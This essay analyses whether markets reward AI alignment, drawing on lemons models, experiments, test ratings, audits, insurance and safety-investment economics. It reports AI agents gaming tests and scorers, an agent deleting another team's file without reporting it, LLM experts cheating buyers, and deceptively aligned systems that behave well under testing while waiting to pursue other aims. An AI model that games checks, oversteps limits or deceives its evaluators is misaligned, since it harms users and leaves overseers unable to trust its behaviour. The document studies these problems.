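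Unlike the owner of a used car, AI developers decide how much to spend on alignment, so a market that starts with only aligned systems can end up with none. Suppose five equally large developers all sell aligned systems for $100 and make $30 on each. If one of them switches to a misaligned system, m rises to 20 percent and everyone's price falls to $88. The developer that switched has cut its costs by $40, so it now makes $58. The others can gain by switching too, and this remains true until none of them sells an aligned system.

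This example assumes that developers know how aligned their systems are. Askell and colleagues doubted that they always would, because failures of neural networks are hard to predict even for people who understand the technology. A developer might believe that its lemon is a good system, but it still knows how much it has spent on alignment. If buyers pay the same whether or not a developer spends the extra $40, the careful developer is at a disadvantage even if nobody, including the developer, can tell whether the money made a difference.

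The example also assumes that buyers treat all sellers alike, but a few well-known companies sell most leading models, and each wants its customers to come back. If customers eventually notice a fault, they can blame the company responsible. This is one reason Akerlof's argument fits used cars better than coding agents that write fake solutions. The argument applies best to faults that customers never notice or can't connect to a particular developer.

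### What people chose in an experiment

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave when some of the AI systems on offer are lemons. Over 30 rounds, 330 participants judged whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was genuine. In each round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for each correct decision.

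A good system was right 90 percent of the time and a lemon 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers didn't tell participants how many were lemons, but participants learned after each round whether the decision had been correct. New systems then replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

Participants also received different amounts of information:

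- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score. All good systems scored highly, but so did a third of the lemons, much as a real system can do well on a benchmark and badly in practice.
- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify every lemon. Only one group received this information, and nine of its ten systems were lemons.

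The researchers assumed, based on earlier studies, that people working alone would be right about 55 percent of the time. The accuracy rates of the good systems and lemons then show when it makes sense to use the AI:

| Lemons among ten systems | Correct if choosing at random | Correct if choosing a high accuracy score | Decisions people gave to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
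| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% |

The last column combines the groups with no disclosure and partial disclosure, which gave decisions to AI about equally often. A person of average ability who wanted to earn as much as possible would always use AI when three systems were lemons, use it only with the accuracy scores when six were, and never use it when nine were.

People adjusted to the number of lemons, but far too little. They overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Thirty rounds of feedback did little to correct this. When nine out of ten systems were lemons, people still gave a third of their decisions to AI and lost money by doing so.

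Partial disclosure helped participants choose better systems, though it didn't change how often they used one. It earned them about 36 more coins per ten decisions when three systems were lemons and 24 more when six were, each equivalent to roughly one more correct answer. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Under full disclosure, participants could identify a system that was right 90 percent of the time, but they gave it only 57.7 percent of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI despite the information.

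Unlike Akerlof's buyers, these people didn't know how common lemons were. Their mistakes could help or hurt sellers of aligned systems. In the earlier example, if 60 percent of systems are misaligned but buyers think 40 percent are, they will offer $76. Sellers of aligned systems can then stay in business, although sellers of misaligned ones make far more. If 40 percent are misaligned but buyers think 55 percent are, they will offer only $67, and sellers of aligned systems will leave a market that could have supported them.

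The experiment tested only buyers' behaviour, because its prices were fixed and no real company was selling anything. Its lemons were inaccurate rather than misaligned. But participants had an easier task than many real customers, because they found out after each decision whether their AI system was right.

### When the AI is the expert

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports a separate experiment in which sellers did have a reason to cheat. It used a game that economists developed to study mechanics, doctors and other experts whose customers can't judge what they need.

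Four buyers each have a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and each can go to one of four experts. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and fixes only small problems. A thorough treatment costs 6 points and fixes both kinds. A buyer who gets treated pays the price either way, but gains 10 points only if the treatment works. A buyer who stays away gets 1.6 points. Only the expert knows which treatment the buyer needs, so the expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem or by charging for the thorough treatment after giving the cheap one.

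Selfish experts with no rules to restrain them will always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Buyers who expect this can still gain from visiting if competition pushes the price down to 3 points. The treatment works half the time, so a visit brings an average of 5 points for a price of 3, a gain of 2. Economic theory therefore predicts that everyone will trade and half the problems will go unsolved.

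Erlei first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play both buyers and experts, running 40 simulated markets under each set of conditions. With no rules, no buyer visited an expert. The experts had set their prices too high, and the buyers expected them to cheat. The same thing happened when experts could charge only for the treatment they had given. When experts were liable, meaning that they had to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer visited one because buyers no longer had to judge the treatment.

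Erlei also varied the experts' instructions. Without a stated goal, the experts tended to cheat, and when told to maximise their own earnings, they nearly always did. With no rules in place, telling them to care about fairness or everyone's total earnings made them mostly honest, but they still attracted no buyers, because the buyers couldn't see the instructions and assumed the experts would cheat. The honest simulated experts were in the same position as a developer that builds an aligned system but can't convince anyone that it is aligned.

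Human buyers were more trusting. With no rules, 66 percent visited human experts and between 44 and 50 percent visited AI experts. Under liability, about 78 percent visited, whether the experts were human or AI. The human experts partly deserved this trust, since about 70 percent cheated nobody. The AI experts, which Erlei had told to maximise their earnings, cheated whenever they could.

Cheating was profitable in markets with no rules. Each group of four human experts earned an average of 3.2 points there, while AI experts without any extra training data earned 5.19, despite attracting fewer customers. The AI experts' four buyers ended up with 3.58 points in total and would have had 6.4 if they had all stayed out of the market. These AI experts were bad for buyers because they had excellent direct alignment with the sellers they worked for.

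One version of the AI expert also looked honest. Erlei gave it records of 300 choices by human buyers and let experts charge only for the treatment they gave. It asked for 4 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the thorough one, so it made 2 points either way and seemed to have no reason to cheat. About two-thirds of human buyers visited it, as many as visited human experts under the same rule, but it gave them the cheap treatment.

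In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal. AI experts that aimed to maximise everyone's earnings took business from both selfish AI experts and human experts, but only when buyers could see the AI's goal.

Each of these markets lasted one round, but real customers can return to a good expert and avoid a bad one. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the simulation with GPT-5.1 over 16 rounds. Falling prices brought most of the AI buyers back, even without liability, but the experts kept cheating unless instructed to care about others. The buyers focused on how low the prices were and mostly ignored which treatment would earn the expert more.

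Letting buyers recognise experts they had used before made little difference. But the simulated buyers knew only how an expert had treated them, while real customers can also read reviews and news reports. Reputation may work better in real markets, at least for faults that somebody eventually discovers. The results also come from only two models in a simplified game, so they are better evidence that repeat business can coexist with cheating than of how often it will.

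### A system that waits

The hardest case is a deceptively aligned system, which behaves well because it is waiting for a chance to pursue other aims. The models AISI tested don't fit this description, since they cheated during the test itself, where a monitor could catch them. A more capable and patient system might not cheat until it was confident of succeeding.

Good experience with a system gives a customer no evidence about whether it is deceptively aligned. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system has an ordinary fault that appears in one task in 1,000. After 3,000 carefully checked tasks without the fault appearing, the customer should lower that estimate to about 0.6 percent, because a faulty system would have produced a clean record only 5 percent of the time. Now suppose the 10 percent chance is that the system is deceptively aligned. An aligned system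 and a deceptive one would both produce a clean record, so after 3,000 tasks, or three million, the estimate should still be 10 percent.

Customer complaints could make the problem harder to see. Training an agent until customers stop reporting falsified accounts might remove the tendency, or it might teach the agent to falsify accounts only when nobody will notice. The developer earns the same either way, and the superficial fix is likely to be cheaper.

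The comparison with ESG ratings is therefore relevant again. Davidson rejected it because an aligned AI is a better product, but until a deceptively aligned system acts on its aims, its customers get the same service as customers of an aligned one, so everyday use gives them no selfish reason to switch.

Buyers might still switch to an aligned system out of fear that their own would steal from them, as a reply under Davidson and Hadshar's post suggested. A buyer might have an agent that can spend the $50,000 in their bank account. If they think it has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the money each year, a system that never would is worth an extra $50 a year to them. If they think the chance is one in a million, it is worth an extra five cents a year.

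People seem to react to the possibility of betrayal, at least when they don't know how likely it is. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 participants an AI shopping assistant that would earn them extra money in return for personal data. For some participants, the data might leak to a seller that would charge them more. Others faced the same possible loss from a random surcharge instead of a leak.

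When participants knew that the chance of a loss was 30 percent, about half used the assistant, whether the loss would come from a surcharge or a leak. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, 56 percent used it if the danger was a surcharge, 42 percent if it was a leak of their answers about money and risk, and 34 percent if it was a leak of their age, gender and income. Participants facing a leak also said they would feel more betrayed than those facing a surcharge. Nobody knows the chance that an AI system will act against its owner, so fear of betrayal could affect what people buy even if the danger is small.

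However, these participants could only accept the assistant or do without it, and doing without AI doesn't reward the developer of a safer system. They also bid for a label that would identify safe systems, offering on average close to the 15 coins, or 30 cents, that it could be worth to them. But people facing a surcharge bid about as much to avoid it, so the bids show that people will pay to avoid losing money, but not clearly that they will pay extra to avoid betrayal.

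Customers who fear theft might also be satisfied once AI agents stop stealing, even if the agents still have dangerous aims. A system waiting for a much larger opportunity has good reason not to risk exposure by emptying one customer's bank account.

If customers can't tell which systems are misaligned, their fear of misalignment will hurt developers of aligned systems too. Suppose buyers in the earlier lemons example think that 20 percent of systems are misaligned, so they offer $88. After reading reports of agents stealing from their owners, they raise their estimate to 60 percent and cut their offer to $64. Aligned systems cost $70 to supply, so their developers leave the market. If the reports had identified the misaligned systems, buyers would have been willing to pay up to $100 for the others.

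## Whether tests, audits and insurance can inform buyers

Buyers who can't identify misaligned systems might rely on people who can, as Davidson suggested. A government institute, a regulator or a rating firm could check the technical argument that a model is aligned, and everyone else could read its findings.

Engineers call such an argument a safety case. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has four parts: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. For the restaurant owner's booking agent, the objective might be at most one invented reservation in 10,000. The argument might be that the agent can enter a booking only with a diner's message attached, and the evidence might be 50,000 trial bookings with no invented reservations. If the trials used only one brand of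 booking software, an owner who uses another brand is outside the scope and can't rely on the result.

Checking such a case once for everybody makes economic sense. If the check costs $2 million and saves each of 100,000 restaurants $50, the total saving is $5 million. But no single restaurant would pay $2 million to save $50, and they can all use the result for free once it is public. The money therefore has to come from a government, a charity or the company that sells the agent.

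Relying on a tester also works only if the test measures the fault that matters to the buyer and the tester has no reason to prefer a pass. Buyers must then understand the result and use it when they choose a product.

Testers may also have no safety case to check. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* describes a field that hasn't agreed on a method or on when a case is adequate. Few companies try to publish one, mostly because the work is substantial and the benefit unclear, as we'd expect if customers don't pay for it. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* considers AI that outperforms top human experts. If companies build such AI within four years, it puts their chance of producing a safety case that justifies high confidence below 20 percent, and calls it doubtful that any of them would hold back solely because they lacked one.

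A safety case is easier to make for a weaker system, because the developer can argue that the system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever it tries to do. That argument is useful to the public, but a restaurant owner can't use it to judge whether the system will invent reservations.

### How accurate a test has to be

In the earlier lemons example, an aligned system was worth $100 and cost $70 to supply, while a misaligned one was worth $40 and cost $30. When 60 percent of systems were misaligned, buyers offered $64, so sellers of aligned systems left the market.

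Now suppose an institute tests every system and publishes the results. Its test passes 90 percent of aligned systems and 20 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 systems, 36 of the 40 aligned ones pass, along with 12 of the 60 misaligned ones. Three-quarters of the systems that pass are aligned, so buyers will offer $85 for one, which is enough for sellers of aligned systems to stay in business despite the test's errors.

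It stops working if misaligned systems learn to recognise it and behave well while it lasts:

| Misaligned systems that pass | Aligned share of passing systems | Buyers' offer for a passing system |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | $85 |
| 40% | 60% | $76 |
| 60% | 50% | $70 |
| 85% | 41% | $65 |
| 100% | 38% | $62.50 |

Once more than 60 percent of misaligned systems pass the test, the offer falls below $70 and aligned systems disappear again. A test that every misaligned system passes is slightly worse than no test, because it rejects only aligned systems.

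Even the accurate version of the test may not lead a developer to build an aligned system. At a price of $85, an aligned system earns $15 if it passes and can't cover its costs if it fails, so its developer expects $13.50. A misaligned system has a 20 percent chance of passing and earning $55. If it fails, buyers know it is misaligned and pay $40, which still leaves a profit of $10. Its developer expects $19, so a developer too small to affect the price would rather build the misaligned system. Publishing test results can therefore keep aligned systems on sale without giving developers a reason to build more of them. If the law kept failing systems off the market, the developer of the misaligned system would expect only $11, and building an aligned system would pay better.

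Anthropic researchers warn that a model may act differently when it recognises a test, and they found signs of this in some of their own audits. They also caution that one model may fail less often than another partly because the researchers didn't find the set-up most likely to make it fail.

Testers can also miss cheating that happens during their tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of Cybench logs. Kouremetis found that when models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1 percent of successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1 percent of the time. NIST's 0.3 percent is a share of all logs and Kouremetis's 37.1 percent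 is a share of successes, so they aren't directly comparable. But the gap is so large that a buyer who saw only one of these audits could misjudge how common cheating is.

Testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot cheating, and both can be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in a set of coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This should make it easier to count accurately how often models take the planted shortcuts, but a model may still find others that nobody planted.

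### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that comes close to what Davidson had in mind. One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models, each showing the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

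*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
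|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures give a buyer information that would be very hard to get from using the models. Differences as large as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are not due to chance. Suppose a firm's own work tempts models to cheat a tenth as often as Gray Swan's scenarios do, and each undetected cheat costs the firm $300. Over 1,000 tasks, cheating would cost it about $240 with Astra, $1,230 with Fable 5.2 and $18,840 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even if the assumption of a tenth were badly wrong, the firm could still have good reason to avoid Gemini 3.8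 Flash.

Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a buyer shouldn't rely much on its small lead over Gemini 4 Neon. The scores also don't show how often a model will cheat in an accounting office or a restaurant, where the opportunities to cheat are different. And a model that cheats only when it is confident that nobody is watching could get an excellent score.

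The ranking also depends on the hazard. In Gray Swan's test of resistance to prompt injection, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest. A firm whose agent opens emails from strangers may reasonably care more about prompt injection than about cheating. An overall safety grade would be easier to understand, but someone would have to decide how much each hazard counts, and that differs between buyers.

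Gray Swan is more independent than a developer that tests its own models, though not completely. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It keeps its test items secret so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are good.

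Ratings also go out of date quickly. The UK institute AISI tested GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview for its July report on cheating, according to CyberScoop. By the time Gray Swan launched its tracker in December, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2. Unless testers work about as fast as developers, their ratings will describe products that buyers have already replaced.

It is too early to know whether buyers will act on the tracker. Erlei and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for doubt, since participants who could identify a good AI system often still made the decisions themselves. But the main customers for ratings are probably companies that choose a model for thousands of employees, and they have more to gain from reading the table than a participant who earns ten cents for a correct answer.

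### Safe models and safe companies

People who can't follow ratings of individual models may prefer to ask which company is safe. In November 2026 a large group of well-known people signed a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. By their count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

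Two weeks later, Anthropic's newest models were among the seven that cheated least in Gray Swan's results. This is compatible with the signatories' statement, because Gray Swan measured what a model does with the customer's work, whereas the signatories were concerned with what the company may build next and what that could do to everyone. A customer may fully agree with the statement and still have almost no selfish reason to cancel a subscription, because one cancellation hardly changes the risk.

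A company's conduct can still matter to a selfish buyer. Much of the public evidence about any model comes from its developer, so a buyer who relies on a system card is trusting the developer. A developer can also change a model after a customer has built a business on it, or give it a secret loyalty that no outside test detects. These are reasons to want an honest supplier, but the statement is a poor guide to these risks. Its signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have had the same idea of a safe company. A customer who left Anthropic would also have to choose another supplier, and a verdict on Anthropic alone would be little help in choosing one.

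Company names are an equally poor guide to how a model behaves. One Google model cheated in 8.0 percent of Gray Swan's runs and another in 62.8 percent. In the AISI figures that The Next Web published in July, an Anthropic model had the lowest cheating rate and an OpenAI model the highest, but in Gray Swan's December results an OpenAI model had the lowest. The tasks and models were different, but a buyer who chose a company in July and didn't check later results would have missed the change.

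### Auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. These steps are voluntary, though the accord leaves open the possibility of turning them into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

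The companies later agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The auditors will therefore start work before they have a standard to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

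Even a thorough audit of this kind may do little to help a customer choose between models. The auditor examines a company's controls, but a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still sell a model that invents reservations. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's board. Unless the company publishes it, customers will learn only that an audit took place, which will be true of all six companies.

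The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year. In the test-accuracy example, buyers won't pay enough to keep aligned systems on sale if auditors pass more than 60 percent of misaligned ones, whether because the auditors are lenient or because the systems can recognise the test. A public body could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and setting the fee, with the company still paying.

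These audits could still do some good. An auditor with access to a company's internal records may find dangers that no customer would see, and a board may act on the report to protect the company. But this benefit would come through the company's management, so customers would be no better informed.

### What insurers did

Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy than auditors do, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. So far, many insurers have declined to cover AI risks.

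Most American firms have a general liability policy, which pays if the firm injures or defames someone or damages property. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, July 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from these policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage caused by the firm's products or completed work. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply them.

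*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a month later, 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force and no state-approved product replaced the lost cover. By November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned brokers that most of their clients hadn't checked. Many other policies don't mention AI at all, so firms and insurers are left to argue after a loss about whether it is covered. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have begun to write AI cover explicitly into their main commercial policies, while American insurers still concentrate on exclusions.

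A few specialists did offer AI insurance in 2025. Armilla, a start-up, arranged cover through Lloyd's of London for firms whose AI tools perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combined it with audits and insurance. Insurers can't simply reuse the standards they already apply to hacking. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites a figure from the entrepreneur Erin Kenneally that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it would benefit if they accepted the figure.

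An insurance exclusion can give a buyer more reason to want an aligned system. Suppose the restaurant owner's agent posts false reviews without asking, and the neighbour sues for defamation. If the policy covers the claim and every restaurant pays the same premium, the owner has little reason to care which agent is less likely to do this. If the policy excludes the claim, the owner would have to pay the neighbour and should care a great deal. But this works only if the owner has read the policy, and the exclusion doesn't help the owner find out which agent is safer.

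### When a premium reveals a risk

An insurance premium that varied with the AI system could help with both problems. The accounting agent invents a figure once in 10,000 tasks, so a firm that gives it 1,000 tasks a year will probably never see the fault. An insurer with 5,000 such customers would see about 500 invented figures a year, compared with 50 if they all used an agent with a tenth of the error rate.

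If each invented figure costs $2,000, the expected loss is $200 a year for a customer of the worse agent and $20 for a customer of the better one. An insurer that adds 25% for expenses and profit would charge $250 and $25. Even a firm that knows nothing about AI can see from these premiums that the better agent saves it $225 a year, and it should be willing to pay up to that much more a year for it.

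But insurers can only price losses that customers discover. If firms notice one invented figure in ten, the premiums fall to $25 and $2.50, and the difference between them shrinks to $22.50 even though the harm is unchanged. Insurance is therefore much better at revealing rare faults than faults that nobody notices. A fully insured firm also has less reason to check its agent's work. An insurer might respond by making the firm pay part of each loss, or by covering only agents that meet a standard.

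Insurers also depend on their customers' losses not all happening together. Suppose 5,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, or $5 million, and premiums of $1,250 per firm bring in $6.25 million. Now suppose all 5,000 firms use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance a year that a bad update causes the loss at every one of them. The average is still $5 million a year, but when the bad update happens the insurer owes $500 million, or 80 years of premiums. An insurer could reasonably refuse to sell that policy even if it knew the probability exactly. This is a realistic worry because a few companies supply most of the leading models.

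Insurance premiums don't reflect the full harm of a catastrophe, because an insurer promises to pay only up to a fixed limit and can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer has a policy that pays up to $1 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. A developer that eliminated the danger would save roughly $1 million a year in premiums, about one ten-thousandth of the expected harm it prevented. If the catastrophe killed everyone, raising the policy's limit wouldn't help, because nobody would be left to collect. The insurer would also have no earlier claims to help it estimate the probability.

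## How much safety a profit-seeking developer pays for

A profit-seeking developer spends more on preventing harm when it would bear more of the cost of that harm. A developer with a $1 billion insurance policy bears almost none of the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The maker of a coding agent that fakes its work bears a much larger share of the cost of the faked work, because customers who discover it can leave.

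Suppose a system would do H of expected harm, and spending s on safety cuts this to H·exp(−ks), where k measures how well the spending works. If the developer bears a share t of the harm, its total cost is s + t·H·exp(−ks). That total is lowest when

s = ln(tkH) / k

If this comes out negative, the developer spends nothing. With H = 1,000 and k = 0.1, and all amounts in millions of dollars, every $7 million of spending halves the harm:

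| Share of the harm the developer bears | Spending on safety | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $46 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $23 million | $100 million |
| 1% | Nothing | $1,000 million |

A developer that bears 10 percent of the harm spends half as much on safety as it would if it bore all of it, and ten times as much harm remains. If it bears only 1 percent, it spends nothing, because the first $1 million would prevent about $95 million of harm but save the developer slightly less than $1 million.

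The developer bears part of the harm through lower prices. If half the harm falls on customers, and they notice a fifth of it and reduce what they will pay accordingly, the developer bears 10 percent of the total. If courts also held the developer liable for a fifth of the harm to everyone else, its share would double to 20 percent. It would then spend $30 million on safety, and the remaining harm would fall to $50 million.

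Damage to reputation is harder to estimate, because a fault in one product can reduce sales of a company's other products. An embarrassing fault might hurt the developer more than it hurts anyone else, which would put t above 1. But t can also be negative, as with flattery that customers enjoy or false reviews that bring a restaurant more business.

The formula leaves out safety work that also makes a system more capable, which a developer may pay for regardless of its share. It also assumes that the developer knows H and k, but nobody knows either for a kind of harm that has never happened.

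### When two companies share the work

Many customers buy AI from a downstream firm that builds its product on a model trained by an upstream provider. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that serves several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When this happens, the agency loses its reputation, but the provider suffers no direct loss.

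The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Each company looks ahead to what the others will do later, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

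a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents after only minimal safety training, and N is the effective number of training examples. The exponent β determines how quickly the cost of accidents falls as N grows. If b is $10 a booking and β is 0.5, accidents cost $1 a booking with 100 examples and 10 cents with 10,000.

The provider's examples are less relevant to any one firm's work, so Tsoy discounts them by raising their number to a power ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help as much as 100 of the firm's own.

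Each firm has a target for N and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the target is 300 and the provider's training is worth 100, the firm adds 200. If the provider raises its contribution to 150, the firm adds only 150, which saves it money but leaves accidents just as common. Safety improves only if the provider supplies more than 300 by itself, which it may do if it serves many firms.

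Competition makes firms aim for more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. When one travel agency reduces its accident costs, it can sell more, partly by taking business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. With five firms, a product similarity of 0.8 (where 1 means identical) and a β of 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm gains 3.7 times as much from cutting its accident costs as the industry does, so it aims for 2.4 times as much safety training as would maximise total profit.

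This may still be too little for everyone else. Consumers benefit when lower costs lead firms to sell more at lower prices. If we count that benefit, the five firms in the example still do too much, but two firms would do too little. Neither comparison includes the harm accidents do directly to consumers. In an appendix, Tsoy finds that including this harm raises the best level of safety if training can prevent most of it. If much of it is unavoidable, the best level can fall, because safer AI lets firms sell more, which causes more of the unavoidable harm.

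Adding competitors also doesn't always make products safer. In this example, going from two firms to five in a market of fixed size would cut each firm's target by about a quarter, because each firm would sell less and so gain less from lowering its cost per sale.

The provider has a different problem because it negotiates with each firm separately. A firm can go without the AI if the talks fail, so the two sides divide the gain from a deal according to their bargaining power. Suppose the provider could spend $6 million on safety training that would save each of ten agencies $1 million. If it has half the bargaining power, its fees rise by $5 million in total, so it would lose $1 million and won't do the training, even though the provider and agencies together would be $4 million better off. The agencies would be willing to cover the provider's loss, but it has to train the model before it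 negotiates, and each agency negotiates alone, so none of them offers. With twenty agencies, the provider's fees would rise by $10 million, and it would do the training.

Tsoy finds that if a regulator moved part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match and safety would stay the same. However, adding new liability can increase safety, at least where training can prevent most accidents.

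All of these results exclude catastrophic risk. Tsoy models frequent, fairly cheap errors that become steadily rarer as a company collects more training data, and assumes the firms can pay for them. None of these assumptions fits an AI system that seizes power. The finding that firms invest more than is best for industry profit is therefore no reason to think the market supplies enough protection against catastrophe.

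### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A regulator might respond by setting a minimum level of safety for the finished product. In Tsoy's model this never reduces the companies' total investment in safety, though a very strict rule can lead firms to do without AI. But Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a simpler model with one provider and one firm and find that a weak rule can reduce safety.

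The provider first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the firm can then improve it. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. In Laufer and colleagues' main example, revenue equals the final level, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If they split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

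Now suppose the law requires the firm to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The provider can spend nothing and leave the firm to meet the requirement alone. The firm complies because its revenue of 0.245 slightly exceeds its costs of 0.240. The provider also earns 0.245, which is more than it would earn without the law, but the product is slightly less safe than it would be without the law.

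The loss of safety can be larger. With the same equal split, a minimum of 0.38 would also lead the provider to do nothing, and safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.38. If the minimum were below 0.375, the provider would earn more by carrying on as before. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety, because the product must be at least as safe as it was without the law. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum would reduce safety.

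Regulating both companies can work much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the firm must reach 1, each earns 0.25, and the product is twice as safe as it was without regulation. Both companies already wanted this outcome, but neither could trust the other to do its part. So a company that asks for regulation may be acting in its own interest, even if the rules apply to it.

Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining probably matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree how to share revenue before anyone invests, so the provider keeps its share even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's model, they set fees after the provider has invested, and a provider that does less gets a lower fee. In practice, a weak rule may therefore be more likely to backfire when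 a firm has signed a long contract at a fixed price than when it renegotiates with every new model.

### The buyer who is almost ready to leave

Tsoy treats customers as having the same tastes. If tastes differ, a company that charges everyone one price has to focus on its marginal buyers, the ones who would leave if the price rose slightly. Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) showed that a monopoly can therefore choose the wrong quality, because prices don't reflect how much its other buyers value an improvement.

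Suppose an AI agent is worth $150 a year to each of 500 accountants and $100 to each of 500 students. The developer earns the most by charging everyone $100, which brings in $100,000. An honest version would be worth $40 more to each accountant and $5 more to each student, or $22,500 in total, and the training needed would cost $15,000. Society should want the developer to do that training.

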